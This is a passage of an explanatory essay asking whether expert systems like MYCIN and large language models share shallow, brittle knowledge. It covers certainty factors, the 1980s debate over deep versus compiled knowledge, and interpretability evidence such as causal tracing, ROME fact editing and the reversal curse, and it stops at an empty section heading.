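# Do expert systems and large language models fail in the same way? Shallow knowledge, brittleness and the evidence from interpretability

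## What it means to say that expert systems and language models fail alike

Expert systems date from the 1970s and 1980s. Each answers questions in a narrow field by applying if-then rules that its builders obtained from human experts. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and its developers usually train it further to answer questions and solve problems. Expert systems performed well on familiar cases and badly on cases just outside them, and the usual explanation is that their rules recorded what experts conclude but not why. Some researchers see the same weakness in language models. Others think the resemblance is superficial, or that it held for earlier models and is fading.

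### Two ways of holding knowledge

A standard example of an expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, divides the program into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, most of them of the form "if the evidence supports A and B, then it supports C". The inference engine selects which rules to apply and combines their conclusions. MYCIN's engine mostly worked backwards. To establish C, for example, it looked for a rule that concluded C. If that rule required B, it looked for a rule that concluded B, and if that one required A, it asked the physician whether A was true. An inference engine can also work forwards, from the known data to the conclusions that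 follow.

Because the rules were separate from the engine, the physicians on the project could follow the system's reasoning and criticise it. But people had to supply all of the knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the central limit of expert systems, which apply their rules consistently but cannot learn patterns from data by themselves. Expert systems were also deliberately narrow. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the expectations around expert systems with the results of actual projects. They took the word "expert" to imply specialisation as well as competence, and wrote that a system often owed its success to its narrow focus.

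A language model is trained on text, and nobody writes its rules. A modern model is a network of simple numerical units joined by billions of adjustable connections, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the weights to make the correct one slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can generate text one word at a time by making plausible choices, as an article in Communications of the ACM describes.

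In *Position*, a review of common claims about large language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) propose defining them by three conditions: the model can generate text, its training text is very large (they suggest at least a billion tokens, or word-pieces, for English), and people reuse what it has learned for other tasks. The definition specifies how a model is made and used, but not how it works internally. They note that even an n-gram model, essentially a table of how often short runs of words occur, qualifies if someone compiles it from enough text. So "it only predicts the next word" could describe a lookup table or something much more elaborate.

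The debate relies on four terms. *Shallow knowledge* links situations to answers without the causes or principles that make the answers right. A driver who has learned "if the car won't start, fetch the jump leads" has shallow knowledge, and will fetch them even when the tank is empty. Chandrasekaran and Mittal's *Deep Versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, first presented in 1982, described most expert systems of the time as collections of "pattern -> action" rules without a deep understanding of the field.

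*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of competence on cases slightly outside those a system was built or trained for. Similarly, a tourist with a phrasebook may order dinner perfectly but be unable to answer the waiter's question.

A model's *training distribution* is the range of examples it learned from, together with their frequencies. The frequencies matter as much as the range. For example, a learner driver who has had forty lessons on dry suburban streets, one in the rain and none on ice will still find rain unfamiliar.

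In a *distributed representation*, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Colours on a screen work like this. The screen makes orange by mixing red and green light in a certain proportion, instead of using a separate orange lamp, and the same red lamp also contributes to purple and white. An engineer could identify the MYCIN rule behind a piece of advice, whereas the knowledge behind a language model's answer is spread over weights that also serve many other answers.

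### Symptom, cause and remedy

"Language models fail as expert systems did" can mean three things, and writers often offer evidence for one as if it settled the others.

The mildest reading is that the two kinds of system share symptoms. Both answer ordinary cases well and make similar errors a short way beyond them. Comparing outputs is enough to test this, and even here the match is imperfect. Language models hallucinate, meaning that they present invented statements as fact. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that expert systems did not, provided that the encoded facts and rules were correct and the engine was sound, because every conclusion followed from identifiable knowledge by explicit steps. But a rule can be correct for every patient its author had in mind and wrong for one the author never considered, and the system will then reach a wrong conclusion by traceable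 steps.

A second reading is that both kinds of system make errors because they link situations directly to answers, without the reasons that connect them. *AI and World Models* (2026) puts this bluntly for language models, claiming that they have patterns of words and no facts, and that hallucination is one result. This is a claim about what happens inside the network, so a list of hallucinations cannot establish it.

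The cause of expert systems' failures is less certain than people tend to assume. Anyone could read the rules and see that reasons were missing, but this does not show that the missing reasons produced the failures. *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) examines the standard complaints, including that the systems could not handle novel problems or detect their own limits. It concludes that the evidence showed only that the systems lacked knowledge in general, not that shallow methods were to blame. If this is right, the claim that language models have the same underlying defect as expert systems relies on an explanation that had not been confirmed for expert systems themselves.

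The Tower of Hanoi shows that the same failure can have different causes. In this puzzle a player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With eight discs the shortest solution takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. In 2025 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, publicised an Apple study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. In the study, leading models failed at such puzzles, which Herbert Simon had solved with a program in 1957. Marcus also reported that many people go wrong with eight discs too, which weakens the argument.

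Suppose two people solving the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi make the same illegal move at step 140. One understands the method (shift the top seven discs aside, move the largest, then shift the seven back on top of it) but has lost her place. The other memorized the three-disc solution and has been guessing ever since. Pencil and paper for keeping track would help only the first. A language model that fails at step 140 might resemble either of them, or neither, and a researcher cannot tell which from its list of moves without varying the conditions or examining the computation itself. This holds whether or not newer models still fail at the puzzle.

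The last reading is about the remedy, for which there are two competing proposals, adding knowledge and changing the design. Karp and Wilkins's diagnosis points towards adding knowledge, although they also thought that a good system needs both shallow and deeper methods. Language models offer a rough test of this proposal. Dietterich (2024), in *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, calls them the first broadly knowledgeable AI systems, so they should be largely free of the old brittleness if a simple shortage of knowledge caused it. The test is rough because a model may have read the relevant fact and fail to use it. Dietterich wants a different design, a new kind of large model without the flaws that companies now spend heavily to work around.

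*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) proposes combining the two technologies by having language models supply the knowledge for rule-based expert systems written in Prolog, a logic programming language. This would reduce the demand on experts' scarce time, and people could inspect the resulting rules. A plan like this makes most sense if the two kinds of system fail differently. If both lacked the reasons behind their answers, an expert system built from a language model's conclusions would still lack those reasons.

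### The main positions

Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, come closest to asserting sameness on all three counts. They say that brittleness, the well-known flaw of 1980s expert systems, "applies equally well" to systems trained on large amounts of data, and they blame the field's preference for expertise over common sense. They argue that more commonsense facts will not cure it without an architecture that applies the right knowledge at the right time. The cause they give for both kinds of failure is therefore somewhat different from shallow knowledge, because they think the systems lack something to fall back on when expertise runs out. Their examples, which include image classifiers, self-driving cars and early GPT models, predate the chatbots now in use.

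Rogers and Luccioni accept half of the comparison. They think that language models don't suddenly fail completely on unfamiliar input, as expert systems typically did, but that they are still brittle, "only in a different way". They were writing about models up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that expert systems captured only the shallowest and most regular layer of expertise, and that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that no complete set of readable rules could express. If he is right, the two differ greatly, but language models could still hold shallow knowledge in the sense used here. Cheng's own example is a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, whose skill with the knife exceeds anything he could write down but who still cannot give the reasons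 for his next cut.

Some people object to calling language models "just" pattern matchers. They accept that the description is true in a sense, but argue that "just" implies that such a system can only recombine what it has memorised and must fail on anything new, which needs separate evidence. Training a network to predict the next word does not determine how it arrives at its predictions. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. At first the network fitted its training examples and failed on sums it had not seen. Later its error on the unseen sums fell almost to zero, and when the researchers examined its internal workings they found a general procedure that treats addition as rotation around a circle. This result refutes the claim that networks of this type can only memorise. It does not show how often a full-sized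 language model does more than memorise, because this was a toy network trained only on arithmetic.

### Senator's comparison of two booms

Another comparison is between the industries around the systems. *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), an essay based on a conference panel with several founders of expert systems, found a precedent for the enthusiasm for machine learning in the 1970s and 1980s. Ted Senator (2026) extends the parallel to language models in *Implications for AI Research*, a paper for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He treats both technologies as ways of capturing knowledge, each of which came to dominate research, drew heavy investment and called for specialised hardware. They differ mostly in the details of these shared features.

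| | Expert systems, 1980s | Language models, 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the knowledge | Human experts, coded by hand | Text on the internet, extensive but uncurated |
| Open to inspection | Yes, as explicit rules | Hardly or not at all, as weights |
| Special hardware | Small production runs, sold mainly to research laboratories | Chips from some of the richest companies, integrated with other computing |
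| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion in 2024, for corporate AI of all kinds |
| AAAI paper titles naming the technology | 9 in 1982 | 264 in 2025 |

The last two rows exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the 1985 figure is a typical estimate for expert systems alone and the conference was far smaller in 1982. The recent growth is still striking. Senator counted one such title in 2022, two in 2023 and 72 in 2024. He also notes that 78 per cent of organisations now use AI for at least one function, while a project at MIT reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

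Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion. Disillusionment follows when inflated expectations go unmet, and he thinks this is roughly what happened to expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly, and engineers then use the technology as one component among others. Explosion happens when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome for language models, but he doesn't rule out explosion.

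He deliberately leaves aside the technical dispute, including whether researchers will solve hallucination and whether language models can reason, so his history is not evidence that the two technologies share a flaw in how they hold knowledge. He lists brittleness among the reasons expert systems fell, along with their lack of common sense and inability to learn, but some of his other reasons would have applied even to a program with perfect understanding. General-purpose workstations overtook the costly special machines. Companies needed AI that worked with their databases, but the early systems were standalone. Diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so even a program that solved it would have saved doctors little work.

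## Why expert-system rules work without containing their reasons

*The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article on how MYCIN handled uncertainty, notes that the program advised only on meningitis and infections of the blood. MYCIN worked out which organisms were probably causing an infection and recommended drugs to cover them. It eventually had about 500 rules and did well in formal tests, even though the program left out most of the medical reasons behind those rules.

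### From the goal back to the questions

Each consultation started from one "goal rule", which Clancey (1982) reproduces in simplified English in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. The rule's conditions were to gather information about the patient's cultures (samples grown in a laboratory) and current treatment, decide whether any organisms in the cultures needed treating, and consider circumstantial evidence of other organisms. Its conclusion was the best therapy. The inference engine worked backwards from these conditions through the other rules to questions for the physician.

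Clancey, who worked on the project, traces one such question. MYCIN has already established that a patient, J. Smith, has bacterial meningitis and that only circumstantial evidence about the organism is available. It then asks whether Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The question comes from three rules:

1. Under rule 543, treatment with corticosteroids is evidence, in a patient like this, for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). The engine therefore needs to know whether Smith has received these drugs, which impair the immune response.
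2. Under rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The engine now needs to know whether Smith is immunosuppressed.
3. Under rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. So the program puts that question to the physician.

The physician answers no to the broad question. Rule 343 then applies, which makes rule 395 apply, and rule 543 does not apply because one of its conditions is false. The physician therefore does not have to answer two narrower questions.

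To determine whether the meningitis was bacterial, the engine tried every rule about the type of meningitis, in numerical order. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, explains that most rules gave only partial support to a conclusion, so the engine could not stop at the first one that succeeded. The builders had a practical reason for making the engine work backwards from conclusions to data. If it had started from the patient's data, either the program would have had to interpret a physician's description of the case or physicians would have had to learn a special language for entering it. Because the program asked the questions, it usually needed only one-word answers.

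The book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, treats it as somewhat surprising that such a simple method was enough for expert-level reasoning. The problem was easier because MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms. It could have gone through the list one by one, asking about the evidence for each organism, and reached the same diagnoses, though the consultation would have been unpleasant for the physician.

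### Certainty factors

The physicians who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the builders attached a certainty factor to most conclusions, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, gives the arithmetic.

Suppose that a rule of strength 0.7 has two conditions, and that the program holds them with certainty 0.9 and 0.8. The rule needs both conditions, so the engine takes the smaller number and multiplies it by the rule's strength:

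0.7 × min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

A second rule then supports the same conclusion with 0.4. Simple addition could take a total past 1, so the new evidence instead closes 40 per cent of the gap between 0.56 and certainty. For two positive values X and Y, the formula is X + Y(1 − X):

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

The result is the same whichever rule comes first.

The engine originally gave too much weight to evidence against a conclusion. It totalled the evidence for and against separately and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would cut it to 0.199. Because MYCIN ignored conclusions below 0.2, one contrary rule could override any amount of support. In about 1977 Bill van Melle changed the formula for values of opposite sign to (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)),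 which leaves the same conclusion at about 0.99. In the worked example, a contrary rule of −0.4 would take 0.736 back to exactly 0.56, cancelling the effect of the second rule.

These numbers aren't probabilities, though they look like them. According to the chapter on uncertainty, they combine how likely a conclusion is with how much it matters, and sometimes with the author's doubts about the rule itself. For example, the rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them, and that a consistent version requires pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If two findings are signs of the same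 underlying fact, the engine counts that fact twice.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's advice depended on exact certainty factors by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended therapy in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the organism list changed in nine cases and the therapy in three. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result has a plausible explanation. Chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug covers many organisms. MYCIN's good advice therefore depended mainly on having the right links between findings and organisms, and little on precise degrees of belief, since small errors about which organism was present often left the treatment appropriate.

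### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules concerned the antibiotic tetracycline: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." This wording is from Clancey's 1982 paper; his *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) gives the age as 7. In the *Notes*, Clancey recalls writing an essay in April 1975, a few months after he joined the project, about why this rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct, even though he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows".

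The missing reason is a short causal chain. In a young child, tetracycline binds into developing bone (chelation) and permanently discolours the teeth, so a physician should avoid the drug. The last step is social, since it depends on people not wanting blackened teeth. MYCIN had only the start of the chain (the child's age) and the end (no tetracycline).

For most children the omission makes no difference. But suppose a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only effective drug available. A physician who understands the chain knows that tetracycline won't kill the child and that the infection might, so she can decide to accept stained teeth. As Clancey puts it, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." She also knows to return to the rule if another drug would work. MYCIN had no representation of the harm the rule was meant to prevent, so it couldn't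 weigh that harm against the danger of the infection.

Someone could fix this case by adding an exception for life-threatening infections. The program would then give the right answer, but only because a person who understood the reason had worked out the exception in advance.

The rules left out strategy and basic facts as well as causes. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) analyse a rule that treats alcoholism in an adult with bacterial meningitis as evidence for the organism *Diplococcus pneumoniae*. The rule's conditions run in a fixed order from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis, which encodes a strategy of moving from general diagnoses to specific ones. The age condition serves only to stop the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. The rule works because alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth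 to the lungs. MYCIN had access to none of this, and it had no record that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is a bacterium.

The rule format also did not distinguish causes from coincidences. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives two examples: a chance finding that left-handed people at one hospital have more *E. coli* infections, and the fact that streptomycin can cause deafness. As rules, both would have the form "if A, then B", so an engine that uses only the form would treat them alike. The program could still perform well because the people who wrote its rules had already decided which links to trust.

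### Why the builders left the reasons out

Efficiency is the simplest explanation. Clancey points out that the steps from a patient being a young child to avoiding tetracycline are generally the same for every patient, so a program that went through them each time would do more work for the same answer. Likewise, a student who always reasoned from the underlying model would be slow. In other cases nobody can check the middle steps. Physicians often can't observe how an organism reached the brain's lining, so they infer the route from the diagnosis rather than the other way round. Clancey concluded that causal principles are useful for checking a finished diagnosis and when a case stops making sense, but that physicians don't ordinarily use them to make a diagnosis.

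Getting knowledge out of experts also took a lot of work, a problem that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN's builders first tried a semantic network, in which labelled links join concepts, but struggled to turn even a page or two of a medical textbook into a sufficiently rich network. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking the physicians to tell everything they knew was "totally useless". The builders had more success when they discussed difficult cases one at a time, encouraged the physicians to justify their questions and decisions, and wrote down single inferences for them to criticise.

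These conversations must have produced some reasons. Whoever wrote a complicated rule could even attach a written justification, but it was for people to read, and the engine could not reason with it. Giving the engine reasons it could use would have meant deciding where to stop, because every step in an explanation has a further explanation. Clancey notes that the explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches chemical bonding. He and his colleagues later had to recover the missing material when they rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as NEOMYCIN, a version meant for teaching, and they needed many hours with the original rule writers to untangle what the rules were doing.

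A more radical explanation is that experts cannot put much of what they know into words. The philosophers Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus both held this view, and Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Clancey found something similar when the team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed. Very often the physicians could not, or they gave hesitant reasons after a long pause. He took this to mean that they weren't consciously going through those reasons when they made decisions.

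When experts don't give a reason for a rule, their silence is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than it might seem. A physician may have forgotten a reason she once learned, never have learned it, or be relying on a correlation that nobody has explained. She doesn't know the reason tacitly in any of these cases. A reason she does give may also be false. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the link is still sound and the explanation still helps people remember it.

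By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt that building an expert system meant transferring knowledge already in experts' heads to a machine. He thought the MYCIN team had been constructing new models of medicine, including concepts that the physicians had not used before. If so, the physicians never had some of the reasons missing from the rules. But neither this nor tacit knowledge explains why the tetracycline rule omits its reason, since that reason was known and fits in a sentence. Efficiency explains the omission much better.

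### The dispute over deep and shallow systems

In the 1980s, researchers argued about whether leaving out the reasons for rules was a defect. Chandrasekaran and Mittal gave the boldest defence of leaving them out, and *What is a deep expert system?* (Keravnou and Washbrook, 1989) sets out their thesis. They distinguished *compiled knowledge* from shallow knowledge, meaning rules of thumb with no justification except that they work. Someone derives compiled knowledge from a deeper understanding, and the system then uses it without going back to that understanding. A compiled rule and a shallow one might look identical and differ only in where they came from. Chandrasekaran and Mittal argued that once the compilation for a particular task is complete, the compiled rules can solve every problem in that task that the deep model could solve, and far more efficiently. The deep model would still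 be useful for giving fuller explanations.

Put like this, the thesis is nearly true by definition, because a compilation that missed a solvable problem would not be complete. The practical question is whether anyone can complete one for a field like medicine. Clancey describes an unexpected outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of meningitis caused by the organism coccidioides. Patients normally had to travel to the San Joaquin Valley to be exposed, but freak winds had blown the organisms from there to the coast. A rule that linked the disease to a recent visit to the valley would compile the usual route of exposure and fail in the outbreak, whereas a physician who knows why the visit matters could take the wind into account. A better rule might refer to exposure instead of travel, but the program would then need a way to infer exposure from a weather report, and the list of such inferences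 has no obvious end.

The restriction to a particular task also matters. Clancey's teaching program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to instruct medical students, but rules good enough for giving advice could not supply the justifications or the general approach that students needed. Chandrasekaran and Mittal can accept this, since teaching is a different task. However, their thesis supports MYCIN less than it may appear to, because MYCIN's developers had not systematically derived the rules from a model of disease. Clancey thought the rules were "compiled" only in the sense that someone could expand them into smaller steps afterwards, which does not guarantee that they cover everything a good model would.

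Karp and Wilkins doubted that shallow methods had caused the known failures, and added that the early expert systems already used most of the methods that their critics called deep. MYCIN's builders similarly defended the rule format. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the description "shallow" was largely true of MYCIN, but argues that rule-based systems don't have to be shallow, because an expert can "decompile" a rule into its causal steps and write those as further rules.

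Adding the causal chain to the tetracycline rule would not change the program's decision. The program would go from the child's age to chelation, then to stained teeth, and then to "don't prescribe". To break the rule sensibly, it would also need to represent how bad stained teeth are, how dangerous the infection is, and how to weigh one against the other. This supports Karp and Wilkins, since the missing knowledge could be added as rules. But the arrangement of the knowledge also matters, because two systems with the same facts might differ in how many new problems they can apply them to. *Major Lessons* acknowledges that causal steps written as rules are usable only within the chains of inference where they fit, while an engineer can use a circuit diagram for many different purposes.

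A fair test would compare two systems with the same knowledge, one arranged as direct links and the other around causes. Comparing NEOMYCIN with MYCIN comes close. NEOMYCIN's builders separated the disease categories, causal links and strategy that MYCIN's rules had combined, but they also added other diseases that cause headache and fever, and new knowledge about how diseases develop. If NEOMYCIN handled a case better than MYCIN, either change could be the reason.

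Keravnou and Washbrook thought a causal model alone would not make a system deep. They also wanted several methods of reasoning and a way to switch between them as a case required, an explicit model of the data the system receives, and some knowledge of neighbouring fields. Finally, they wanted a record of which conclusions depend on which facts, so that the program could revise its conclusions if the user withdrew an answer.

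One of their examples is a program by Davis that found faults in electronic circuits using a description of how the parts connect and what each part does. It began by assuming a single, constant fault. If that assumption could not explain the symptoms, the program dropped it and considered multiple or intermittent faults. Keravnou and Washbrook suspected that this ability to change assumptions mattered more than the reasoning from structure and function. They also objected that the design had no place for the shortcuts people learn from experience.

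Their proposal explains what "deep" might usefully mean, but they assume that an expert system should reason as human experts do. They list the differences between the programs and people, then treat those differences as the causes of the programs' failures. Karp and Wilkins found too little evidence for that last step.

In his 1993 paper, Clancey concludes that a program can lose robustness when its builders spell out why its rules work, a drawback that none of these three arguments covers. His example is a rule he had built into NEOMYCIN, to ask a general question before a specific one. The rule makes sense when time is short and the specific finding is rare. If a programmer replaces the rule with those conditions, the program needs information on how common each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It will also stop asking the general question first in other situations where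 doing so might have helped.

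## How language models can state facts they cannot use

MYCIN couldn't weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection because nobody had given it the reason for the tetracycline rule. A language model trained on medical text has probably processed that reason many times, in many wordings. If it still gives bad advice about tetracycline, it may have stored the reason in a form that it can recite but not use. Experiments on simpler facts show how this can happen.

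### How a network stores and retrieves a fact

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately.

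Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward parts, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, work as a memory. Leaving out minor terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector at one position. Each row of K is a "key", and multiplying x by a key gives a large number when the text so far fits that key's pattern. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. Each remaining number scales the corresponding row of V, called a "value", and the layer adds up the scaled values. A value can make particular next words more probable.

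To test this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

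A key and its value look rather like an if-then rule, but a typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer. In at least 68 per cent of the examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. An engineer therefore can't trace an answer to one key. Researchers still use this account of feed-forward layers, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it only "one interpretation".

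Training on the sentence "The Space Needle is in Seattle" adjusts a model's weights to make "Seattle" more probable after "The Space Needle is in". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, suggest that this adjustment adds information about Seattle to the model's representation of the Space Needle. The adjustment depends only on that one prediction, so it need not make "Space Needle" more probable after a mention of Seattle.

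Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where such a fact comes back out. They used a causal intervention, meaning that they changed an internal state of the network to see whether its output changed as they predicted. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. They ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its internal states.
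2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one internal state to its value from the normal run, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward layers, which peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve properties of the subject once its name is complete, and that attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the prompt, where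 the model produces its answer.

The copying involves some selection. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that the requested attribute ranked, on average, about 1,000th among the possible tokens in the subject's representation just before attention extracted it and moved it to first place. When the researchers substituted representations of the subject from earlier layers, which the feed-forward parts had not yet enriched, successful extraction fell by up to half.

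### Changing a stored fact

If a layer maps a key for the Space Needle to a value for Seattle, it should be possible to change the value. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They computed a key vector k for the subject and a value vector v that would make the model produce the new answer, such as Paris. Then they replaced one weight matrix W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

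Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, the intended output. The formula includes the matrix C, which summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, to keep the outputs for other keys as close as possible to their original values.

The researchers tested the method on 7,500 false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and did so for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. It still gave the right answer about similar subjects 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. A successor method could edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

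The edits spread to new wordings, but they did not spread as a change of belief should. Meng and colleagues needed separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". When they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. Neither claim follows from the new fact, but such claims are common in text about famous medical scientists. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible claims that have no basis in evidence.

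Editing MYCIN could also leave inconsistencies. If research had shown that tetracycline was harmless to teeth, someone would have had to find every rule that relied on the old belief, because the rules did not record their reasons. But where several rules shared an intermediate conclusion, such as whether a patient was immunosuppressed, improving how MYCIN reached that conclusion would have affected all of them. The ROME results suggest that a language model has no such shared entry for a fact and the same fact stated in reverse.

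A successful edit is only weak evidence of where or how a model stores a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the places where causal tracing shows a strong effect only very weakly predict where editing works. An engineer can apparently insert a fact somewhere other than where the model stores the original. The need for separate edits in each direction therefore doesn't prove that ordinary training stores facts in one direction only. Testing that directly requires teaching a model facts through training rather than editing.

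### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues ran that test by inventing celebrities and fine-tuning GPT-3 (training the existing model further) on sentences about them. The description always came before the name for some celebrities, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and after it for others. Each group had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. The researchers then asked the model for the name given the description, and for the description given the name.

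When the question gave the description, as the training sentences had, the largest GPT-3 model named the right person 96.7 per cent of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1 per cent of the time. For facts that the training sentences stated with the name first, it scored 50.0 per cent on questions in the same order and 0.0 per cent on questions in the reverse order. In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak link. Bigger models, more data and extra examples of facts stated both ways did not help.

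They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the child only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is more tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, and its privacy training may have made it withhold some names.

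People also find backward recall harder, such as reciting the alphabet from Z to A, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as a complete failure to reverse a fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence is not always a correct inference, so a fair test has to ask for the proper inverse. If a model has learned who a man's mother is, for example, the test should ask who that woman's son is.

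The failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in gaps, and 0 per cent for Llama, which learns to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. These models did much better on reversed questions.

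Work from 2026 has made the cause clearer but has not shown that the problem is gone. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which one block of a weight matrix holds links from A to B and another holds links from B to A. Training only on forward (A to B) sentences leaves the second block at zero, so the network scores the right reverse answer no higher than the wrong ones. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models could learn what an inverse relation means and still fail to reverse a fact. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal.

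*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little evidence that a model trained on a fact in both directions forms a single, more general representation of it. Measurements of the networks' internal states were more consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction. If so, training in both directions resembles adding an exception to the tetracycline rule, which fixes one anticipated case without supplying the reason.

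MYCIN's engine also applied each rule in one direction. But each rule was stored as text with its premise and conclusion labelled, and the engine already looked up rules by their conclusions. A programmer could write a short routine to look them up by their premises instead, without adding any medical knowledge. A next-token model needs more training to gain the same ability.

In everyday use, the reversal curse mostly affects obscure facts. Large text collections state well-known facts in both orders, which hides the problem, but they mention most people and things only rarely. Golovneva and colleagues therefore expected the reversal curse to persist even in a model trained on the entire internet.

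### A hundred thousand invented people

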